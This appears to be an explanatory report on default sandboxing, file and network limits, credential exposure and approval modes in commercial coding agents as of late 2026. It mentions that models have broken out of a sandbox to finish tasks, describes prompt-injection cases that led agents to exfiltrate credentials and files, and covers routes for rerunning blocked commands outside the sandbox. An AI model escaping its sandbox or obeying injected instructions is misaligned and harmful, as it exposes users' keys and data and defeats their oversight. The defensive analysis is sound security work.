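# Default sandboxing and environment separation in commercial coding agents

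## What a coding agent can reach and which settings limit it

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user asks for something in ordinary language, such as a login page. The agent then opens the project's files, changes some of them, installs any software libraries the change needs, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The agent's default settings, which apply unless the user changes them, determine which files it can open or overwrite, which computers on the internet it can contact, and whether anyone reviews an action before it happens.

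In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that Codex uses a language model in the cloud and a program on the user's computer, called the harness, which handles the conversation with the model and carries out the commands it returns. The harness passes those commands to the shell, the part of an operating system that starts programs from typed instructions. Operating systems mostly attach rights to a person's account, so a command that the harness starts has the user's rights. Unless something limits it, Wiesen writes, Codex "can do everything the user can do".

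That covers much more than the project. Developers' machines hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system), often in plain files at well-known locations. For instance, `~/.aws/credentials` holds keys to an Amazon cloud account. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are automatically available wherever a program runs. Much of the code that runs with this authority has had no human review. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents under Linux, lists as examples shell commands that the model proposes, scripts from package registries (public collections of ready-made code) and third-party plugins.

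### Four controls

Vendors and users can narrow an agent's reach with four controls.

- File limits fix which files the agent's commands can read and which they can change. Reading and writing are separate matters. A common arrangement confines writing to the workspace, the project folder in which the agent is meant to work, and leaves most of the disk readable.
- Network limits fix which internet addresses the commands can contact. The limit can be total, or it can take the form of a network allowlist, a list of the domains that commands may contact.
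- The approval mode decides which actions need approval and who gives it. An approval prompt puts the question to the user. An automated reviewer, which is a second model, answers in the user's place. A bypass mode removes the question and, in some products, the file and network limits with it.
- Separation of development from production keeps the agent's work away from the live system. The production environment is that live system, with real users and data. The development environment is a separate copy in which programmers make and test changes.

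File and network limits on a laptop do not by themselves separate the agent from production. A network rule that lets the agent reach a database allows both a harmless query and a command to delete every record. Which of these the agent can run depends on the permissions of the account it logs in with. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production.

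### Permissions and sandboxes

A permission is a decision made inside the product. A sandbox is a limit that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the files and network addresses a process can reach, whatever the agent or the user decided. The two act at different moments, though product menus often list them together. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code settles permissions before a command runs, based on the command's text and, in one mode, a second model's judgment of it. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the limit still holds if an approved command does more than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly distinguishes a sandbox mode, which sets what Codex can technically do, from an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask.

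Permissions and sandboxes also fail differently. A permission fails when whoever decides is mistaken, while a sandbox can fail because its boundary includes something valuable, because it has a technical flaw, or because the dangerous process was never inside it. The last case is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, tools such as package managers and test runners inherit Codex's sandbox boundary when the agent starts them. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, according to its documentation of late 2026. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and local helper servers that the user connects run with the user's full access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states the general rule that a sandbox no longer protects completely once an agent can call a helper tool that runs outside it.

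When a command fails inside the sandbox, some products also let the agent ask to rerun it outside, and approval removes every file and network limit for that command. Anthropic considers this a weakness in Claude Code's design because user fatigue or persuasive injected text can be enough to get a command approved.

### How the operating system holds the boundary

Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and most sandboxes enforce their limits there. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, which the sandboxes in both Codex and Claude Code use. Codex runs each command through the system tool `sandbox-exec` with a profile that matches the chosen sandbox mode, and the kernel blocks anything the profile does not permit.

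On Linux, developers combine several tools. Bubblewrap starts a command in its own namespaces, which are private views of the system where folders outside the workspace can be read-only or missing and the network can have no outside connection. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and can block whole classes of them. Landlock lets a process restrict itself. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a process cannot lift these restrictions and that every child process inherits them. Landlock's network rules apply to ports rather than domains, so Landlock alone cannot allow one website and block another. Windows has no single ready-made tool for this. Wiesen's team built a Windows sandbox from dedicated user accounts, restricted access tokens and firewall rules.

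All of these run the agent's commands on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so hostile code would have to break out of the software that hosts the virtual machine before it could touch the user's system. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) bases its security argument for small virtual machines on this separation and notes that many cloud providers use them to run untrusted code. The user chooses which folders appear inside the virtual machine, and the rest of the disk is absent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes along these lines that run every command from Claude Code or Codex in a separate Linux system with access only to chosen folders and hosts.

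Containers and small virtual machines provide stronger isolation, but their images need maintenance and their start-up time adds up when an agent runs many short commands. *Sandlock* reports that a sandbox built from kernel features adds about 5 milliseconds of start-up time and completes a run 44 times faster than Docker, a common container system. Isolation also shuts out a company's own security software, as Anthropic learned from business customers who could not see what happened inside its virtual machine.

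A network allowlist also needs a proxy, a program that passes traffic on. In Claude Code, the sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, and environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) direct traffic to it. The proxy checks the requested hostname against the allowlist, then connects or refuses. The lack of a direct route enforces the limit, because a program that ignores the variables gets no connection. Wiesen's first Windows prototype relied on the variables and similar tricks without blocking direct connections. It stopped many ordinary tools, but he judged it only "advisory" because any program could still connect directly.

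Even an enforced allowlist usually checks only where data goes, not what it contains. Anthropic warns that code can sometimes hide its true destination behind a permitted hostname, and that a broad entry such as `github.com` can let code send data out. In one case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a planted file led Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went to Anthropic's own servers, which the product had to allow. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission for everything a program can do at that address.

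File limits and network limits depend on each other. If the network is open, a process that cannot write outside the workspace can still read private keys and send them out. If the disk is writable, a process without network access can change a file that another program will later run with full access, such as a shell startup file, and reach the network that way. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to such files even inside the workspace.

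### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by their source. A user may, through malice or carelessness, tell the agent to do something harmful, such as run a destructive command the user does not understand. The agent may take a harmful step nobody asked for; Anthropic has seen its models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. An outsider may also attack, often by prompt injection, in which the agent reads content containing hidden instructions and may mistake them for the user's. Prompt injection is possible because a single model processes both the user's instructions and the other content the agent reads. As *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, the model cannot distinguish what the user asked for from what a tool returned or a file contained.

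The categories overlap in practice. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a routine task. One step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from an outsider, but the user gave the instruction, so a filter that checks for departures from the user's wishes would have detected none. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped it. The best argument for such limits is that they work without anyone having to determine who is to blame.

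### An installation script that steals a key

Suppose a user asks an agent to add charts to a web page, and the agent installs a charting package that it found recommended on another site. Packages can include an installation script, which runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation. An outsider has written this package's script to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an unknown server.

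With no controls, both steps succeed. The installation looks normal and the charts work. The thief can now do whatever the key allows, which may include deleting the live system.

An approval prompt gives limited protection here. It shows the command that installs the package but not the script that commits the theft, so a user who asked for charts has good reason to approve it, and a professional programmer probably would too. An automated reviewer has the same difficulty unless it inspects the package before the command runs. Prompts work better when the agent itself issues a command that names the credential file, because the path is then visible, but the user must understand it and still be reading the prompts after approving many of them.

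If a sandbox limits writes to the workspace but leaves reads and network access open, the script can no longer copy itself into the user's startup files. It can still steal the key, because that only requires reading it and sending it over the network.

With the network off, the script reads the key but cannot send it. The installation is also likely to fail because it has to download the package, a problem that teaching slides from UT Austin warn students about with Codex. If the user then allows access only to the package registry, the package can be downloaded and the script still cannot reach the unknown server. But if the user runs the installation outside the sandbox instead, the script can send the key. A script that cannot send the key might still copy it into the project folder, where a later upload of the project could publish it.

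If no credential is stored on the machine, a hostile script cannot read one, whatever the other settings are. The agent may still need to use a service that requires a key. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a proxy outside the boundary that adds the key to outgoing requests, so the agent "never sees the credential itself". A hostile script could misuse this connection while it runs, but it could not steal the key. The damage it could do in that time depends on what the key gives access to, and a key that works only in the development environment puts no real user's data at risk.

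### What the evidence can establish

Documentation records how a vendor describes its product at a given time, and it quickly goes out of date. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found in November 2025 that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI has since moved to bubblewrap, starting with version 0.115. Source code is better evidence of what a given version does, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish their sandbox code, but the code doesn't show which settings people keep.

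Most usage data comes from the vendors' own logs, and a count of approved prompts does not measure how many of those approvals were mistakes. Surveys can cover several products, but the answers depend heavily on who was asked. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community and university forums, and treats the results as an informal signal.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single control. The 24 thefts in 25 runs show that one prompt worked almost every time on one system, but not how often anyone encounters such a prompt. Incident reports show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and often how it happened. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and a theft like the one in the charting package may never be reported.

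## File and network defaults of agents that run on the user's computer

Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, four widely used coding agents, now have built-in sandboxes for work on the user's own machine. Copilot was the last to get one. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 2 June. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, general availability followed on 7 October for Copilot's command-line tool, its app, and VS Code sessions that run through the editor's Agent Host. When Cornelißen compared the four products on 8 October, Codex started with the sandbox on, as did Cursor in the mode its maker recommends. Claude Code and Copilot left it off until the user turned it on.

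### Product names in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Cursor a few months earlier, renamed it Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) and *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) both report the change. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had already used the name in May for a separate coding agent that runs in the terminal. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes that agent's plan mode, in which the user can approve or rewrite the agent's plan before it starts. This approval step does not limit which files or network addresses the agent can access.

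Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that the Cursor desktop app is now the Grok Build desktop app, and that the older terminal tool continues as its companion but runs on Cursor's harness. In texts from the summer of 2026, "Grok Build" therefore means xAI's original agent, and from December it means the former Cursor and its companion. The company documented the settings below before the change, under the name Cursor. It told users that the editor and agent sessions would keep working, but it rewrote the app from scratch, so some defaults may have changed.

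Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness Engineering* that Google named Antigravity CLI as the successor to Gemini CLI in May and ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers on 18 June. Companies with Gemini Code Assist licences can still use it. Google publishes Gemini CLI's source code but not Antigravity CLI's, so outsiders can check Google's sandbox only in a product that most individual users can no longer use.

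### The defaults side by side

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and Cursor's *Run Modes* list most defaults path by path. The Copilot entries come mainly from Cornelißen's comparison, and the Gemini CLI entries from the source code that Barbaste and colleagues read. The MCP servers in the last row are programs that give an agent extra tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. WSL2 is a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside Windows.

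| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor (now Grok Build) | GitHub Copilot | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 | Cursor, October 2026, version 3.23 | Cornelißen, 8 October 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026, version 0.50.0 |
| Sandbox on by default? | Yes | No; the user runs `/sandbox` | Yes, in the recommended mode, Auto-review | No; the user runs `/sandbox enable` | Built in, but code studies disagree on its status |
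| Commands may write to | Workspace and temporary folders | Once on: workspace, a temporary folder and folders the user added | Workspace and temporary folders | Once on: a restricted part of the disk | Paths set by a policy for each mode |
| Commands may read | The whole disk (Linux code, version 0.144.1) | Most of the disk, including credential files | The whole disk | Once on: a restricted part of the disk | Paths set by a policy for each mode |
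| Network | Off | Once on: an allowlist that starts empty | An allowlist of nearly 100 domains | Once on: configurable limits | Hosts set by a policy for each mode |
| Operating systems | macOS, Linux, Windows | macOS, Linux, Windows only through WSL2 | macOS, Linux, Windows only through WSL2 | macOS, Linux, Windows 11 | macOS, Linux, Windows |
| Outside the sandbox or under other rules | Web search; connected apps and MCP tools | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | File tools, web fetches, MCP servers | Parts of the agent other than shell commands; MCP servers run inside | Other tools follow approval modes |

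Codex recommends write access to the workspace when it opens a folder under version control (a system such as Git that records changes), and read-only access otherwise. Edits in a folder without version control may be impossible to undo, so starting with read-only access protects the users who are least likely to have a backup. According to OpenAI, some set-ups start read-only until the user marks the folder as trusted.

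Cursor's "yes" needs a qualification because its changelog and security page describe different defaults. The changelog lists Auto-review as the "recommended default" from version 3.6, released on 29 May 2026. In that mode, shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a second model reviews calls that do not run there. But Cursor's general *Agent Security* page, as it stood in September, states that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. Existing users may have kept an older setting, but Cursor does not explain the difference.

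A company's own policy can also change its employees' defaults. Cursor can make Auto-review unavailable if an administrator blocks Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the two small models that do the reviewing. Employees then work in Allowlist mode, where the sandbox is optional. An administrator who only wanted to restrict models could therefore weaken the file and network limits without noticing.

### The stolen key under each default

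Take again the charting package whose installation script reads a cloud key from `~/.aws/credentials` and sends it to an unknown server.

Codex blocks network access by default, so the installation cannot download the package and Codex asks the user for permission. The theft fails unless the user approves running the installation outside the sandbox. This is the strictest of the documented defaults, but it interrupts package installation, one of the most common tasks in programming.

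Cursor's default avoids that interruption because its built-in allowlist covers the main package registries, so the installation can succeed inside the sandbox. The script can then read the key, because reads are open, but it cannot reach the unknown server. However, the allowlist also includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, and wildcard entries for Google, Cloudflare and Vercel domains that host storage services. Anyone can open an account with these companies, so an attacker who has read Cursor's published list could write a script that includes a login for such an account and uploads the key there. Anthropic warns of the same risk with `github.com` in its own product.

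With the sandbox off, as it is by default in Claude Code and Copilot, no technical barrier keeps the script from reading the key once the installation has permission to run. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the allowlist starts empty, and in the ordinary permission mode Claude Code asks the user about each new domain. The user can refuse, allow the connection once or allow it permanently, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (May 2026). Claude Code therefore asks once about the registry and again about the unknown server. The second question is more useful than the original request to install a package because it names an address that has no obvious connection with charts, but a user who approves the first question without reading it may do the same with the second.

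Codex blocks network access for sandboxed commands by default. The simplest way to enable it is with one line in a settings file, which gives those commands unrestricted outgoing access. To limit access to an allowlist, the user has to turn on a separate, less visible proxy feature, which is off by default. The allowlist starts empty, and the proxy also blocks addresses on the local network.

### Credentials within reach

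Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all let sandboxed commands read files far outside the project. Anthropic states this most explicitly, listing `~/.ssh`, where developers keep keys for logging in to other machines, and `~/.aws/credentials` as readable by default. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code also inherit the program's environment variables, including any passwords or tokens stored in them. The clearest evidence for Codex is its code, which on Linux gives a command read-only access to the entire file system and then adds write access for chosen folders.

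Vendors allow broad read access for a practical reason: compilers, language tools and system libraries are spread across the disk, and commands that need them fail if they cannot read them. Cursor also offers a narrower limit. Since version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, users can change "Read access" from System, the default, to Workspace. On macOS and Linux, sandboxed commands can then read only the project, the system paths that common tools need and any folders the user has added to a list. The setting also applies to the agent's built-in file reading and searching. If the agent wants to read a file elsewhere, Cursor shows the user the file's full path and the reason for the request. Customers on Enterprise plans can require Workspace mode for all their users.

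Claude Code users have to set up the equivalent themselves. The sandbox setting `denyRead` stops shell commands from reading a path, but it does not stop the agent's own Read tool. A permission rule that denies the Read tool access to a credential file covers both routes, because Claude Code also applies such rules to sandboxed commands, according to Anthropic's May documentation.

OpenAI offers a comparable option called permission profiles, which can deny access to a path such as `~/.ssh` or to every file that matches a pattern. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a page from July 2026, describes them as a beta feature that does not combine with the older sandbox settings. If `sandbox_mode`, one of those older settings, appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally follows the older settings and ignores the chosen profile. A key could therefore remain readable despite a correct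 rule denying access to it, because of one line in another file.

Before each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY, or whose values look like GitHub tokens. Claude Code has a setting to protect environment variables, but the user must enable it. Neither measure protects credentials stored in files, so preventing their theft still depends on limiting network access.

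### Tools and helper programs outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but its built-in tools follow permission rules instead, so the sandbox's domain allowlist does not restrict a page fetch. Anthropic justifies this in *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026) on the grounds that these tools do not start arbitrary code and that permission rules already control them by path or domain. This reasoning is good for a hostile installation script, which cannot call the agent's tools, but weaker for prompt injection. An agent that follows hidden instructions can read a credential file with the Read tool and then fetch a web address that includes the file's contents, and only the permission rules would stop it.

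Helper programs are a larger gap because they can run any code. In Claude Code, hooks, which are commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set moments such as after every edit, have the same full access as local MCP servers. So do language servers, which give an editor information about the code, and some plugin components. Mods, a kind of plugin whose code runs inside Claude Code itself, are also not sandboxed, and neither are most commands that the user types directly into Claude Code.

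Copilot runs its local MCP servers and language servers inside the sandbox by default once the user has turned the sandbox on. Cornelißen contrasts this with both Claude Code and Cursor. According to Cursor's September security page, the user must approve each MCP connection and then each tool call, unless the tool is on a list of exceptions. In Auto-review, the second model can judge individual calls instead of the user.

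Codex always asks before an MCP or app tool takes an action that the tool labels as destructive. Because the label comes from the tool, a mislabeled or malicious tool could avoid this check. By default, Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains and does not open live pages, which reduces the chance that the agent reads newly planted instructions. If the user switches to full access, searches also go to the live web.

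For agents that work unattended, Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime rather than the shell sandbox alone. Each of these encloses the whole program, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Unattended agents most need this wider boundary because nobody is watching them, but these options take more work to set up than the product's shell sandbox, which takes one command.

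### Windows, and machines where the sandbox cannot start

Protection varies considerably by operating system. Codex has a native Windows sandbox, built by Wiesen's team, and can also use its Linux sandbox through WSL2. Claude Code has no native Windows sandbox. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it planned one, but in November its documentation still directed Windows users to WSL2, a container or a virtual machine. Cursor's sandbox on Windows also runs through WSL2.

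Copilot's sandbox supports Windows 11, but its network limit is weaker there. On macOS and Linux, Copilot forces traffic through a local proxy. On Windows, the limit works only if each program respects the proxy settings, a weakness that Wiesen's first Codex prototype also had. An agent advertised as having a sandbox on Windows may therefore enforce a full boundary, enforce a partial one, or require the user to install Linux first.

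On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages, bubblewrap and socat. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, an administrator must also add a security profile before bubblewrap can create its private view of the system. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's May documentation. The normal permission rules still apply, but a user who typed `/sandbox` and missed the warning would have less protection than they thought. The `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents Claude Code from starting without the sandbox.

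Cursor handles the same failure differently. The July 2026 edition of Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Linux kernel 6.2 and two kernel features as minimum requirements, and says that on older systems Cursor asks for approval before it runs commands. This is safer because nothing runs unconfined without a decision, but it leaves every decision to the user, who may have preferred the sandbox to avoid judging shell commands.

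Codex's sandbox may not work inside Docker, because the container can block the kernel functions it needs. OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. It warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. The advice suits a container that holds nothing of value besides those credentials.

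### Version-control folders kept read-only

Git stores a project's history in a hidden `.git` folder inside the workspace. The folder also contains hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as saving a new version, and a configuration file that can name programs for Git to start. If a sandboxed command could change these files, it could add a script that would run with the user's full permissions the next time the user worked with Git in an ordinary terminal.

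Codex keeps the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold instructions and settings for agents. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, as in some Git set-ups, Codex protects that folder too. Cursor protects only the Git configuration and hooks, the VS Code settings folder, and its own sensitive configuration files.

Codex's wider rule stops sandboxed commands from rewriting or deleting the project's recorded history. However, saving a new version in Git writes to `.git`, so even this routine step has to run outside the sandbox. Cursor's narrower rule permits normal Git work and blocks the two obvious places for a planted script, but sandboxed commands can still damage the history. That damage is an inconvenience for an experienced developer with a copy on GitHub, but a beginner whose only copy is on the laptop may lose the only way to undo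 a bad edit.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which Claude Code uses for its sandbox, protects files differently on macOS and Linux. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the protected files only once, at launch, so hooks in a project that the agent downloads or creates during the session are not protected.

None of these rules protects the project's own files from an agent that is allowed to write to the workspace, because the sandbox does not distinguish useful edits from destructive ones. Cursor also stops its agent from deleting files automatically, through a product rule that is separate from the sandbox. The company advises users to keep their work under version control because the agent's edits are saved to disk immediately.

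### Running a blocked command again without limits

Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all let the agent ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. They differ mainly in who can refuse. Codex sends the request to the user by default. In Cursor's Auto-review, a second model reviews the request, and Cursor notifies the user only if that model rejects it and the agent still tries to proceed.

When a command fails, apparently because of a sandbox restriction, Claude Code prompts Claude to analyse the cause. Claude may then retry the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, which runs it outside the sandbox if the normal permission process allows it. If a user or company sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, Claude Code ignores this parameter, and only commands on an exclusion list can run outside the sandbox.

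Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests excluding all `docker` commands from it. But Docker can start a container that has access to the rest of the disk, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket amounts to access to the host. A user who follows the compatibility advice therefore loses much of the sandbox's protection, unless the permission rules for `docker` are strict.

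Cornelißen thinks very few people know about the option to leave the sandbox. The option matters because a strict default blocks more commands, which leads to more requests to rerun them. A developer who often installs packages will see these requests more often in Codex, which blocks network access by default, than in Cursor, which has a long allowlist. A strict default could therefore lead users to grant broad approvals later, but this depends on how they respond to the requests, which can't be determined from documentation.

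### What two readings of the source code add

Outsiders can check some products' documentation against the program itself. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026) compares the code of 13 open-source agents. Barbaste and colleagues examined 11 systems in July, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Six agents appear in both studies, which together cover 18.

Codex's code closely matches its documentation. Barbaste and colleagues examined version 0.144.1 and found the documented mechanisms on all three operating systems, with `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only inside the writable workspace. They rate Codex's investment in sandboxing as the most serious among the eleven agents. They also found that Claude Code's sandbox is optional, as Anthropic describes it. This finding is less certain because it rests on a copy of the source that circulated after an exposure in March 2026,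 and by July Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206, which may differ.

Of the eleven agents, four are from commercial model developers. Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for three operating systems, Claude Code has an optional one, and Mistral Vibe has none. Aider, OpenCode, Pi and OpenClaw also have no built-in sandbox. Even agents with large codebases may lack their own sandbox. OpenCode, with about 578,000 lines of code, relies on permission rules that by default allow almost everything inside the project. Hermes, with about 642,000 lines, leaves isolation to outside systems such as containers and applies no operating-system limit when it runs locally.

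Pi's developers defend leaving out a built-in sandbox, arguing in their security documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The gaps described above, such as readable keys and unconfined helper programs, partly support that argument. But it is a better reason to label sandboxes clearly and extend what they cover than to omit them, since even a partial network limit would have stopped the simplest version of the charting-package theft.

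Rombaut also found varied approaches to isolation among 13 agents. Only Codex had a sandbox built from operating-system features. Five agents ran commands in Docker containers, and three, including Gemini CLI, ran them in the user's ordinary shell. Cline, which works inside a code editor, keeps a hidden Git history from which the user can restore earlier files, but this doesn't prevent damage. Rombaut concludes that interactive agents have not converged on a standard for isolation, although his abstract lists execution isolation as a point on which designs converge. The abstract's description fits agents built for automated bug fixing, most of which use Docker, much better than it fits the products people run on their laptops.

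The two studies disagree on two of the six agents they share. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe a sandbox for three operating systems. For mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research program, Rombaut records ordinary local processes, while Barbaste and colleagues record a choice of Docker and other containers. A change between April and July is unlikely to explain the disagreement over Gemini CLI, because the April edition of the eleven-system study already counted its two largest programs, evidently Codex and Gemini CLI, as having sandboxes across platforms. Rombaut more probably recorded how commands run without extra setup, while Barbaste and colleagues recorded which mechanisms the program contains. If so, Gemini CLI has a capable sandbox that does not confine a new user's commands by default.

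Reading code reveals a mechanism but does not test whether it withstands an attack, and independent researchers have found weaknesses in vendors' sandboxes. Code also changes quickly, and readers can misinterpret it. In July, Barbaste and colleagues corrected mistakes in their April edition, including one about the language used for Codex's command rules, and substantially revised three of its general observations. Some programs, including Claude Code, contain switches that the vendor can set from its servers, so the same code may behave differently for two users.

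Cursor, Copilot, Antigravity CLI and Amazon's Kiro are among the products with the most users, but they are closed source, so outsiders cannot check their defaults in the code. Neither study examined them. Information about their defaults comes only from the vendors and from what users can observe. Cursor's two pages differ on whether a terminal command needs approval, and outsiders could settle the question if the code were published.

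## Who approves an action by default

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but the user, fixed rules or an automated reviewer must still decide whether the command runs and whether it may run outside the sandbox. Most products use all three in a set order, and the default setting determines which one decides when the others don't.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user decides whether to approve an action. The prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description, and the user can approve it once, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command applies permanently in that repository. For file edits, it lasts until the session ends.

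Fixed rules compare a command's text with a pattern and always give the same answer for the same text. OpenAI (2026) lets its staff's agents run `kubectl get`, which displays information about a server cluster, outside the sandbox without approval. A rule is safer when its pattern is narrower. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows almost anything, because Python runs whatever program it is given. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had set that rule.

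An automated reviewer considers the user's request along with the proposed action, so its decision about a command can depend on the situation. Its decisions may also vary between runs on the same case. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes testing Cursor's reviewer repeatedly on the same cases and tightening its policy where the answers varied.

### Starting modes

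| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor (now Grok Build) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026, version 2.1.283 or later | Cursor, November 2026 |
| Starting mode | Sandbox with approval on request | Auto mode | Auto-review, for new users |
| Runs without review | File reads, edits in the workspace, commands that stay in the sandbox | File reads and searches, most edits in the project | Calls on the user's allowlist, shell commands that work in the sandbox |
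| Who decides the rest | The user | An automated reviewer | An automated reviewer |
| When the user is asked | Whenever an action needs to cross the sandbox boundary | After repeated blocks, or under the user's own "ask" rules | When the agent wants to proceed despite a block |

Of these three, only Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default. Its sandbox reduces the number of requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use.

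Gomes and McPeak write that Auto-review is Cursor's default for new users, while existing users can turn it on in the settings. Some existing users have switched without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about a pre-checked "Enable Auto-review" box on approval prompts. Clicking Run with the box checked changed the mode for all later actions. The respondent agreed that this did not make consent clear enough.

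Cursor also stopped offering its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users on 22 May 2026. They can get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty, but a beginner is unlikely to guess that.

GitHub and Google initially left approval to the user. When GitHub released Copilot's command-line tool in 2025, the tool required the user's approval before it changed or executed files, and Gemini CLI's default mode required approval for edits and shell commands. Either company may have changed this since, and Gemini CLI's default may not apply to its successor, Antigravity CLI.

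### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a safe default but acknowledged that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Some users bypassed the prompts with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team customers. They had to enable it themselves, and Anthropic still recommended running it in an isolated environment.

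Anthropic then extended auto mode to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In early June, it offered auto mode as an option to customers who use its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds (Anthropic, 2026). It declared auto mode generally available on 10 July.

The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* record the old mode's change of name from "default" to "Manual". The settings file still accepts `default` as the value for Manual mode, so a user who writes `"defaultMode": "default"` gets Manual mode rather than the current default.

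Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had chosen another default might see a one-time offer to switch, and defaults that an administrator had set stayed in place. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

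That exemption lasted about six weeks. According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the starting mode for interactive sessions on third-party cloud providers on 25 September. A 28 September entry covers terminal and VS Code sessions "on every plan and provider". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists version 2.1.283 as the first in which those sessions start in auto mode by default. Enterprise and API users who have configured nothing therefore start in auto mode too, unless they run an older version. Their administrators can set a different starting mode or disable auto mode.

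A later notice appears to contradict this. On 22 October Anthropic updated its August announcement to say that Enterprise administrators would receive an email before auto mode became the default for their organisations. But the notice concerns "most Claude apps", so it probably refers to products other than the terminal program and the VS Code extension.

On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for sessions that run without a user at the keyboard, if they were on outside providers or had usage reporting turned off. On 16 October it returned these sessions to Manual mode, along with those on fresh installations.

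### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, and later releases have changed parts of it. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block an action and ask rules prompt the user before the action reaches the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Narrow allow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, also remain in force. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules such as `python:*` because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

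Mods, a type of plugin, have weakened this first step. Since 9 November, their own tool calls have run without a prompt even where the user has set an ask rule, although deny rules still apply. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes also turn on without a prompt.

File reads, searches and most edits inside the project then go ahead without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect them through version control, which is little help to a beginner who does not use it. The classifier reviews shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools, file changes outside the project and the launch of subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of the task. Since 23 September, even read-only and sandboxed shell commands have had to wait for review when the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers.

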